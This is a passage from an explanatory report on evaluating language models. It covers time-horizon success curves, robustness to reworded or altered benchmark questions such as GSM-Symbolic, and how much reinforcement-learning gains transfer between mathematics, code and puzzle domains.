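Suppose that at every length, 60% of tasks suit an agent well and have a half-life of 18 hours, while the other 40% suit it badly and have a half-life of 30 minutes. The average success rate is

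S(t) = 0.6 × (1/2)^(t/18 h) + 0.4 × (1/2)^(t/0.5 h).

This curve falls to 80% at about 28 minutes and to 50% at about 4 hours 46 minutes, close to the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5. Success falls quickly at first because the agent fails on more of the unsuitable tasks. Once it fails on nearly all of them, the average falls slowly because the remaining successes come almost entirely from suitable tasks. A mixture of suitable and unsuitable tasks can therefore produce the observed ratio, but these numbers are invented and are not evidence that it did.

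If METR's tasks are a mixture of this kind, the 80% success rate at the horizon is an average over suitable and unsuitable tasks. An agent with these half-lives would complete 98% of the suitable 27-minute tasks and 54% of the unsuitable ones, so a forecast of 80% would be wrong for both. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss (2026) in which the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten, depending on whether it is calculated for a task of typical difficulty for its length or for a random one.

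The time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to its difficulty over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and found that it barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. In this range, a small change in an agent's success rate greatly changes its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Opus 4.5's horizon of 27 minutes is just inside this range.

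A single curve of success against task length cannot distinguish a mixture of constant hazards from a falling hazard. Zhao proves that such a mixture can produce any logistic curve of METR's type with β up to 1. In a simulation where each task had a constant hazard and only difficulty varied between tasks, fitting a Weibull curve gave κ = 0.53, which would indicate a falling hazard under Hamilton's method.

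If a task has a constant hazard, succeeding on it twice is exactly as likely as succeeding once on an otherwise identical task that is twice as long. This also holds for the average success rate over a mixture of tasks, provided that the mixture is the same at every length. The 50% horizon for four successes out of four should therefore be a quarter of the single-run horizon, and shorter still if the hazard falls during the task. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026) in which the four-run horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. Repeated runs therefore agreed more often than either a mixture of constant hazards or a falling hazard predicts.

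Zhao's own tests found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. For the five strongest agents on METR's original suite, the results suggested that the hazard rises, as it would if errors accumulated. On the current suite the result was less clear, and it disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks with measured human times. The tests assume that repeated runs are independent and that the mixture of difficulties does not change with length. Even if the result is correct, the cause could instead be that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. To separate the two explanations, Zhao proposes giving agents the same task repeatedly at several lengths, for example by stopping it at different points.

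## Generalisation to reworded, altered and new questions

Repeated runs show how dependably a model solves one item. Most users will never type a benchmark question word for word, so they also need to know how well the model does when the question changes. Testers call it robustness when accuracy stays the same after a change that should make no difference. Generalisation is success on altered items that require something new, such as handling longer numbers or applying an unfamiliar rule.

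### Six kinds of change

In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) classified 619 experiments from 449 papers on language processing. Their taxonomy has five axes: the motivation for an experiment, the type of generalisation, the type of shift (the difference between training and test data), the source of the shift, and the stage of training where it occurs.

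Let p(x) be the frequency of each input x, and p(y|x) the probability that y is the correct output for x. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a model trained mostly on two-digit sums might be given eight-digit ones, but addition still works the same way. In a label shift, the inputs stay the same and the correct outputs change. A full shift changes both.

The table applies this scheme to changes in the item "Mia has 47 apples and buys 38 more. How many does she have?"

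| Change | Altered item | Type of generalisation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface wording | "Mia has 47 appels, buys 38 more. Total?" | Robustness | Covariate |
| Names and numbers | "Omar has 52 stamps and buys 29 more…" | Robustness | Covariate |
| Irrelevant addition | "Five of the apples are small." | Robustness | Covariate |
| Greater difficulty | Eight-digit numbers of apples | Compositional, if it takes more of the same steps | Covariate |
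| New combination | "She packs them all in bags of five. How many bags?" | Compositional | Covariate |
| Contradictory rule | The numbers are in base 9, so the answer is 86 | Across tasks | Label |

In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 7 + 8 is one nine and six units, written 16. If the question didn't mention base 9, it would look the same as a base-10 question but have a different correct answer, which is a label shift. Hupkes and colleagues point out that adding such information to the input turns a label shift into a covariate shift. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review.

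### Measures of the effect

The simplest measures are the drop in accuracy, a₀ − a₁, and the ratio to the baseline, a₁/a₀, where a₀ is the accuracy on the original items and a₁ the accuracy on the altered ones. They can rank models differently. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested models on school mathematics problems with and without an irrelevant remark. Two of their models had these results:

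| Model | Without remark | With remark | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 points | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 30.5% | 10.1% | 20.4 points | 0.33 |

Mistral looks more robust by the drop and GPT-4o by the ratio. The drop gives the number of extra failures per 100 questions, but it can't exceed a model's original accuracy, which limited Mistral's drop to 30.5 points. The ratio corrects for this by comparing the remaining successes with the original ones. Reports should state which measure they use. The well-known 65% drop in GSM-Symbolic is in percentage points. Phi-3-mini scored 83.7% on the full set of original questions and 18.0% on those with a remark, so it lost about 78% of its successes.

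Neither measure shows changes that cancel out. If ten items go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. A tester can detect this by counting how many of the originally solved items the model still solves after the change. The tester also needs to run the original items repeatedly, because some successes would turn into failures even if the wording stayed the same.

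With many variants of each item, testers can also measure how much scores vary between sets of variants. If the items have a difficulty setting, testers can measure how quickly accuracy falls as difficulty increases.

### Surface wording

Recent models handle many, but not all, changes of wording well. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the format and phrasing of the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. This largely did not affect the stronger models tested, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, when Rabanser and colleagues tested agents with paraphrases on GAIA, several were noticeably affected.

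Typing errors in questions can still lower a model's accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 was nearly as accurate on clean questions with its reasoning mode off as with it on. When the questions contained simulated keyboard errors, its accuracy with the mode on fell by an average of 14.7 percentage points, the largest loss of any leading system in the test. Accuracy fell most on mathematics problems and least on yes-or-no reading questions, possibly because a mathematics problem often depends on every number and quantity word, whereas a passage of prose usually repeats its main points. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the test used samples of 100 questions.

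### Names and numbers

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. It is so widely used that models may have seen its questions and answers in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore turned 100 of its test questions into templates in which the names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 variants of each. They grouped the variants into 50 sets of 100 questions, one from each template, and tested 25 models on them with eight worked examples in the prompt.

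Twenty-two of the 25 models had a lower average on the variants than on the 100 originals. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1% and o1-preview from 96% to 92.7%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had little effect on the average, but changing the numbers lowered it. The paper suggests that some of the originals were in the models' training data, and hypothesises that the models imitate reasoning steps from that data instead of reasoning logically.

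In the results, five pairs of models, each a base version and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, have identical averages and spreads on the variants. Separate tests would be very unlikely to produce this, so some of the figures may be copying errors.

#### The spread between sets

Scores also varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this alarming because the solution steps never changed. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that chance alone would produce such variation. If a model has a 79.1% chance of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of √(0.791 × 0.209/100), or 4.1 points. Gemma2-9B's actual standard deviation was smaller,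 at 3.0 points. The best and worst of 50 random sets are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 13.5 points with Gemma2-9B's standard deviation.

The spread still shows how consistently a model answers variants of the same template. A model that had either mastered a template or not would get all its variants right or all of them wrong, so it would score the same on every set. Gemma2-9B was well short of this pattern. Its standard deviation implies that two variants of the same template received the same mark about 82% of the time, compared with 100% for an all-or-nothing model and 67% if the template made no difference.

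Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone who truly understands a question should solve every version of it, apart from very rare slips. Ivanova and colleagues disagree, counting arithmetic as a mechanical skill separate from reasoning. They show that two of the tested models made more errors in plain addition when the numbers had more digits or carries. This does not explain why scores also varied when only the names changed.

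#### Is the drop real?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the scores on the 50 sets differed from the original score, treating the original score as exact. By this method, Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points is about 12 standard errors. But the original score comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of 3.2 points. When this error is included, the drop is 1.8 standard errors, just below the usual threshold for significance. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but reject those assumptions.

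Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and analysed the results with a statistical model suited to the design. It gives each template its own baseline difficulty and estimates how much the odds of a correct answer differ between the original and its variants. They found a statistically significant change for 8 of the 20 models, before any correction for testing 20 at once. The other 12 may also have had a small drop, since 100 templates are too few to detect one.

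Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. Ivanova and colleagues had noticed this in one template, a question about toys. The original total was 62, but the template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this question by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight remaining models.

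Results under different prompts suggested different causes. Phi-2 still did worse on the variants when the worked examples had new wording, but not when it wrote a program and left the calculation to the computer, which points to weak arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the decline disappeared under every alternative prompt. This could mean that they relied on familiar phrasing, but extreme sensitivity to format is also possible. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent. The evidence supports a real decline in some small models from 2024, with several causes, but not a general conclusion about reasoning in language models.

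### Irrelevant additions

The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from GSM-NoOp, a separate set of questions that each add a remark that should not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Even the accuracy of o1-preview, the best of the 25 models, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Some models did no better when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the remark, but others that were weaker on the ordinary questions improved significantly.

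*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The GSM-NoOp questions were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 questions. Accuracy dropped as it had in the original test. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was truly irrelevant, and kept only 117 questions. On these, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

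Some of the discarded remarks were ambiguous. If a basketball question adds that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", subtracting points is sensible. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that models treat the remarks as relevant because people rarely mention a detail for no reason.

The filter may also have made the test too easy. A language model classified which remarks were irrelevant, so the filter may have removed the questions that language models tend to misread. A second audit, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12% and also found no significant drop, but it too relied on a language model. Human judges would have avoided this problem. The 117 questions are enough to rule out a drop of 30 points, but not one of 3 or 4.

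Ambiguous wording doesn't account for every error in the original test either. In one question, o1-preview had to calculate what Liam should pay now for school supplies. The question also included the fact that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview calculated the total at last year's prices. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* found that by 2025 such failures depended strongly on the model. Among the models it tested, only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the questions contained distracting text.

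### Difficulty beyond the usual range

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made their questions harder by adding clauses. In the standard version of one question, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Adding a clause that lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24. Adding a second clause, which gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, changes it to $18. An easier version of the test has one clause fewer than the standard one.

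| Model | One clause fewer | Standard | One more | Two more | Average slope per clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 84.4% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | −13.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | −7.1 points |
| o1-preview | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | +0.4 points |

If every clause carried the same independent risk of error, accuracy would fall by the same factor with each added clause. For Gemma2-9B, the factors were 0.94, 0.86 and 0.61, so the decline accelerated. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such acceleration as support for their view that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But they also note that a clause does not always add exactly one step, and the last clause may be harder than the others. The results of o1-preview stayed flat, so even in 2024 the decline did not affect all language models.

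#### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, took this approach much further. The researchers used puzzles whose size N sets the difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves N discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, restacking blocks and ferrying a group across a river under restrictions on who may be together. The researchers compared reasoning models with similar ordinary models, for example DeepSeek's R1 with its V3.

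On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models while producing less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero beyond a certain size. The paper describes this collapse as a fundamental limitation that long reasoning delays but does not remove.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out long answers. It also pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. For example, six or more pairs cannot cross the river under the puzzle's rules if the boat holds three. Marking a model wrong on an impossible puzzle is plainly a mistake, but it affects only those puzzles and not the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

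Output limits matter for the Tower of Hanoi because the shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. If each move takes ten tokens and the model can produce 64,000, it can write out the solution for 12 discs (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191 moves). This limit can explain failures on puzzles with 13 or more discs, but not on smaller ones.

Small errors are another possible cause. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, regardless of the size of the puzzle, it will complete 7 discs 88% of the time, 10 discs 36% of the time and 12 discs only 2% of the time. As with Ord's half-life model, a steep fall in accuracy on longer tasks doesn't by itself show that a language model has reached a limit of its reasoning.

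The *Comment* adds that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but follows a simple rule, whereas a river crossing needs few moves but more planning. The *Comment* also proposes accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that prints the moves, to test whether a model knows the method separately from whether it can carry it out. However, many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model might produce a correct one from memory. The original test, with the impossible puzzles removed, is more relevant to a user who needs long procedures carried out without error.

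### New combinations of known parts

Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar elements. Hupkes and colleagues cite SCAN, a 2018 test by Lake and Baroni in which a neural network translates commands into sequences of actions. A network that has learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" should also manage "jump twice". Lake and Baroni left particular combinations out of the training data, and the networks of the time often failed on them.

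This design is hard to apply to a large language model, because nobody can keep "jump twice" out of text collected from the internet. Hupkes and colleagues knew of few systematic attempts in 2022. GSM-Symbolic's extra clauses come close, since they combine a tiered price with a discount. But they also make the question longer, so a failure could come from the combination or the length.

### Rules that contradict familiar ones

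A counterfactual task keeps the form of a familiar task but changes one of its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used arithmetic in base 9 and altered tasks in logic, programming and drawing. Its premise was that a model using a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions, while one using a procedure specific to the usual rule should do worse on the altered version. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 performed better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but worse than on the familiar ones. The paper concludes that their ability depended at least partly on the familiar conditions.

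A drop in accuracy on an altered task is weak evidence by itself that a model lacks understanding, because the altered task may be harder. Most people who understand place value would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10. Comparing models with people on the same items helps to separate the two explanations.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell made such a comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using letter-string analogies. If abc changes to abd, then ijk should change to ijl, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In the counterfactual version, the prompt gives the alphabet a new order. If the order begins g, q, b, m, x, t, d and gqb changes to gqm, then mxt should change to mxd. People still did well with altered alphabets, while the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT models fell sharply. Since the altered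 problems were not much harder for people, extra difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the models' drop.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, defended their earlier finding that models can solve analogies. Solving the altered problems requires finding a letter's position in an arbitrary list and counting on from there, and language models of the time were poor at counting. On this view, a model might correctly infer that the last letter moves one place along and still choose the wrong letter. When GPT-4 could write and run code to count reliably, it solved the altered problems too.

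This reply works if the claim is about analogy rather than counting. It doesn't show that the model alone generalises as people do, since the human participants had no such tool. A simple control is to ask the model only which letter follows t in the new alphabet. If it answers correctly but still fails the analogies, counting doesn't explain the failures.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented languages whose rules conflict with common patterns in ordinary text. The prompt described the rules but gave no examples of correct output, so a model that followed only familiar word patterns would tend to go wrong. The team ran GPT-4o and four other models or settings 50 times on each rule. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models. This is good evidence against the claim that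 language models can only reproduce superficial patterns, because a few clear successes are enough to refute it. The results don't show how often models follow unfamiliar rules in general, and the team does not claim that the models understand language as people do.

### Deciding which changes should not matter

A robustness test assumes that certain changes to a question are irrelevant, which can mean that they preserve the correct answer, the solution steps or the difficulty. The new numbers in GSM-Symbolic preserve the steps but not always the difficulty. Adding a remark meant to be irrelevant preserves the answer only if the reader agrees that it is irrelevant, and the two audits in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* often differed on this. Their agreement was κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

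One solution is to give people both the original and the altered questions. If their accuracy also falls, a similar drop in a model is not evidence that the model is unusually fragile. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the scores of a schoolchild with real understanding would not vary so much when only names change, but they did not test this on schoolchildren.

Human performance is not always the right standard, though. A company whose customers make typing errors needs a model that handles those errors, regardless of how well people handle them. Hupkes and colleagues therefore recommend stating the motivation for a test. A practical test should include the changes that occur in actual use, while a test of human-like generalisation needs human results for comparison.

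### Deciding which questions are new

Whether an item is new depends on what the model saw in training, which developers often keep secret. Hupkes and colleagues call a difference between training and test data an assumed shift if nobody has checked it. They found that experiments relying on assumed shifts were becoming more common, probably because training datasets had become so large and were often not public. The shifts in the table above are all assumed, because they are defined by how an item differs from its familiar form rather than from what a particular model has seen.

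Random generation solves part of the problem by letting testers create new items without seeing the training data. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, so a randomly chosen sum of two such numbers is almost certainly absent from any training collection. But the model has still seen many other additions, perhaps including many with eight-digit numbers, so random generation does not ensure that the kind of task is new.

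A published question generator also becomes less useful over time. Apple released the GSM-Symbolic questions in 2024, and later models may have trained on them or on similar material. A high score in 2026 might therefore reflect better generalisation or more training on the same templates. Some testers keep items private, including some of the ARC-AGI puzzles, but private items can still resemble public ones.

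To find out whether a kind of task is new to a model, researchers need to see or control the training data. Some developers publish both their models and the data, so researchers can search the data for similar questions. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on one set of tasks and test it on another. They still don't know everything that was in the pretraining data, but they can measure what the fine-tuning changed.

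## Transfer from training on one type of task to another

Transfer is the effect that training on one task family, A, has on performance in another, B. Measuring it requires two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on A. The tests of robustness and generalisation described so far used finished models, so a good score on B might only mean that similar items were in the training data. Testing a model on B before and after training on A largely avoids this problem, because whatever the model had already learned about B contributes to both scores. The difference between the scores is what training on A added or removed.

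### Transfer ratios and example savings

One measure compares the benefit of training on A with the benefit of training on B itself:

transfer ratio = (accuracy on B after training on A − starting accuracy on B) / (accuracy on B after training on B − starting accuracy on B).

Suppose accuracy on task B starts at 40% and rises to 46% after training on task A, or to 70% after training on B itself. The ratio of the two gains is 6/30 = 0.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that training on A helped as much as training on B, and a negative ratio would mean that training on A lowered accuracy on B.

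Another measure, example savings, is the number of B examples that training on A makes unnecessary. If a model normally needs 1,000 B examples to reach 70%, but only 800 after training on A, the savings are 200 examples.

The measures can disagree because the ratio describes accuracy on B before any training on B, while example savings describe how quickly the model then learns B. Suppose the two families need the same method but different answer formats. Training on A might leave accuracy on B at 40%, because the checker still rejects many answers in the wrong format, but reduce the number of B examples needed from 1,000 to 300. The ratio is then 0 and the savings are 700 examples. If the families share only the format, training on A might raise accuracy on B from 40% to 46%, but training on 20 B examples might have had the same effect. The ratio is then 0.2 and the savings are about 20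 examples.

The ratio can look too favourable when accuracy is near its ceiling. If accuracy on B starts at 90%, reaches 96% after training on A and 98% after training on 1,000 B examples, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. But the last two points may take most of the B examples, so training on A would save few of them. When transfer is negative, the ratio is below zero, but training on A can still save B examples if the model recovers after a few of them and then learns faster than it would have without A.

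Unequal training budgets also affect the two measures differently. Comparing 50,000 A examples with 1,000 B examples tilts the ratio in favour of A. Example savings don't count the A examples, which makes sense if they cost little and B examples require an expert.

Ratios are imprecise when the gains are small. With 500 independent test items, the 6-point gain in the first example has a margin of error of about ±6 points if the two scores are treated as unrelated. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, and error in the denominator would widen that range.

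### Training on mathematics, code and puzzles

Reinforcement learning for reasoning has concentrated on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, tested whether the gains extend to other domains. They used the base version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, and the instruct version, which had also been trained to follow instructions. They trained separate copies of each version on 20,000 mathematics problems, 12,000 programming problems or 7,800 logic puzzles.

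The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes several answers and a checker marks them. GRPO subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already produces occasionally.

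Direct training raised the base version's accuracy by 25.0 points in mathematics, 6.5 in code and 52.9 on puzzles. The instruct version gained 15.4, 3.4 and 39.1 points. Dividing the gains from other training by these figures gives the following transfer ratios:

| Trained on → tested on | Base: gain in points | Base: ratio | Instruct: gain in points | Instruct: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics → code | −3.2 | −0.50 | −5.4 | −1.59 |
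| Mathematics → puzzles | +13.4 | 0.25 | +4.9 | 0.13 |
| Puzzles → mathematics | +7.0 | 0.28 | +6.5 | 0.42 |
| Puzzles → code | +3.9 | 0.60 | −1.6 | −0.48 |
| Code → mathematics | −3.3 | −0.13 | +1.5 | 0.10 |
| Code → puzzles | +13.5 | 0.25 | +4.0 | 0.10 |

In both versions, training on mathematics improved performance on puzzles and vice versa, while training on mathematics worsened performance on programming. Two of the six ratios change sign between versions. The ratios for code are especially unstable because direct training on code had little effect. The largest ratio in the table, 0.60, comes entirely from the programming test HumanEval. After puzzle training, the base version solved 14 more of HumanEval's 164 problems, but its accuracy on the other programming test fell slightly.

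The effects also aren't additive. Training the base version on mathematics alone lowered its programming score by 3.2 points, and training on puzzles alone raised it by 3.9. Training on both together lowered it by 22.6 points.

### Skills and answer formats

Training on code raised the base version's average score on two puzzle tests, but the gain may have little to do with reasoning. One test uses knights-and-knaves puzzles, where some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The other uses zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues which person has which attributes. After code training, the base version's score fell from 17.9% to 13.9% on knights and knaves but rose from 0.3% to 31.2% on zebra puzzles. The instruct version already scored 31.5% on zebra puzzles before the team trained it. The base version may therefore have been able to solve some of them before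 code training, but failed to give its answers in the required form.

Li and colleagues tested different prompt templates, the standard text around each question, and their results support this explanation. After training on knights and knaves, the base version scored 30.7% on zebra puzzles with the template used in training and 0.6% with another. The instruct version's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, dropped from 73.2% to 1.8% when the template was changed. These changes are larger than most of the transfer effects in the table.

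*Reasoning Gym* (2025) used a smaller Qwen model. Rewards rose steeply at first because the model was learning the answer format, which was rewarded separately. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, averaged over three training runs, although the model achieved little on the games themselves. The paper attributes the algebra gain to a shared skill, satisfying several constraints at once. A control group trained only to use the right format would show how much of the gain this skill explains.

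### Opposite conclusions about mathematics training

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached a favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer and larger model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward for correct final answers. They trained the other with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions generated by a larger model.

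| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval (detecting false content) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

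Reinforcement learning improved all these scores, whereas imitation raised some and sharply lowered others. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities much less than imitation did, even on prompts unrelated to mathematics. This fits how the methods work, since GRPO trains the model on its own answers, while imitation pulls it towards another model's style. But some of the apparent forgetting may again be due to format. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 2.3% suggests most answers were in a form that the marking did not accept.

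The paper summarises transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain in other domains by the average relative gain in mathematics. Unlike the transfer ratio, it doesn't compare the result with direct training on the other domains. A second imitation model trained on shorter solutions had the highest value, 741.5%, mainly because it had improved so little in mathematics. Nearly all of its gain elsewhere came from ACPBench, where its score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. Without ACPBench, its index would be about −25%.

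In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) concluded that gains from reinforcement learning transfer inconsistently and can vanish in domains with different reasoning patterns. They trained a small model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive fields such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics raised accuracy in mathematics by 3.1 points and lowered it in the other two domains combined by 1.8 points, both statistically significant changes. Within those two domains, accuracy rose on code but fell on knowledge-intensive tasks.

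The starting models probably account for much of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues used a base model, which could improve the most by learning to reason at length and finish with a usable answer. Hu and colleagues' model had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, so further training could help it less and harm it more. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy in the other domains rose by 1.4 points, which was also significant. The gap between gains inside and outside mathematics was about 5 points in both cases. Their results therefore support the claim that gains are smaller outside the training domain, but not that they generally disappear.

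The studies also chose different tests and averaged them differently. Huan and colleagues included planning and programming, where the base model improved greatly, while Hu and colleagues included law, finance and medicine. Huan and colleagues' index gives most weight to tests with a low starting score, and Hu and colleagues' average gives most weight to tests with many questions. No experiment has varied the starting model, size and tests separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

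Hu and colleagues' results also include a case where the transfer ratio is misleading. Training on knowledge-intensive problems lowered accuracy on knowledge-intensive tests, and so did training on mathematics. Dividing one drop in accuracy by the other gives a positive ratio, even though neither kind of training helped.

### Which domains benefit from other training

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion weights on one of six domains at a time, using 3,000 examples from each. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains. Logic, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables mostly needed training on the same domain. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar pattern, with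 little or no transfer to logic and puzzles. It also found that the order of training matters, as further training on mathematics lowered a model's science score by 12.9 points.

Both papers suggest that pretraining explains the difference. If a model has seen a lot of mathematics, reinforcement learning may only need to make its existing good solutions more likely, and training on many other subjects could have the same effect. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides some support for this, because training on ordinary chat prompts, with a second network scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. This implies a transfer ratio close to 1, but it also means that little of the benefit of mathematics training was specific to mathematics.

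Cheng and colleagues' pass@k results (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) support the same conclusion. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the untrained 7-billion-weight model caught up with the trained one once both had 64 attempts, so it could already find about as many solutions. On zebra puzzles, the trained model kept its advantage, which suggests it had learned something new.

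Difficulty could instead explain why transfer varied between domains. Within mathematics and code, training on other types of task raised scores more on the easier tests than on the harder ones, and some of the domains with little transfer had very low starting scores. Nobody measured how often the pretraining data contained each kind of task. Cheng and colleagues also used each model's average score on the same tests to choose which saved version to report, which makes transfer look somewhat better than it would on fresh tests.

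Li and colleagues found that training on mathematics raised the zebra puzzle score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.3% to 18.4%. But when Cheng and colleagues tested two versions of the same model that other teams had trained on mathematics, both scored 1% or less. The two studies used different puzzles and different prompts, and Li and colleagues had shown that changing the prompt template alone can lower a score from about 31% to below 1%.

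The effect of mathematics training on coding performance depends on the choice of problems. When Cheng and colleagues trained on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture, accuracy was 5.9 points higher on AIME but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

### The order of learning during pretraining

Transfer could also occur within pretraining, if learning simple skills makes it easier to learn more complex ones. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, through up to the first trillion tokens of pretraining. They tested saved versions of the models on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. For example, one simple task turns "run" into "running", another puts a word in capitals, and a composite task combines them to turn "run" into "RUNNING".

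The team recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, while multi-step arithmetic and complex reasoning came late. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task reached 80% no earlier than either of its components. It came before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3. The order was much less similar across models when the team replaced the fixed threshold with a share of each model's best score.

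A stable order of learning is compatible with transfer but doesn't demonstrate it. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, it gets both right only 72% of the time. So it will reach 80% on the composite task later than on either step, even if the steps are all it needs to learn. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that defines one skill as supporting another if training on the first reduces the data needed for the second. To test this in pretraining, researchers would have to remove the material for one step and see whether the model takes longer to learn the composite task.

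### Pretraining without language

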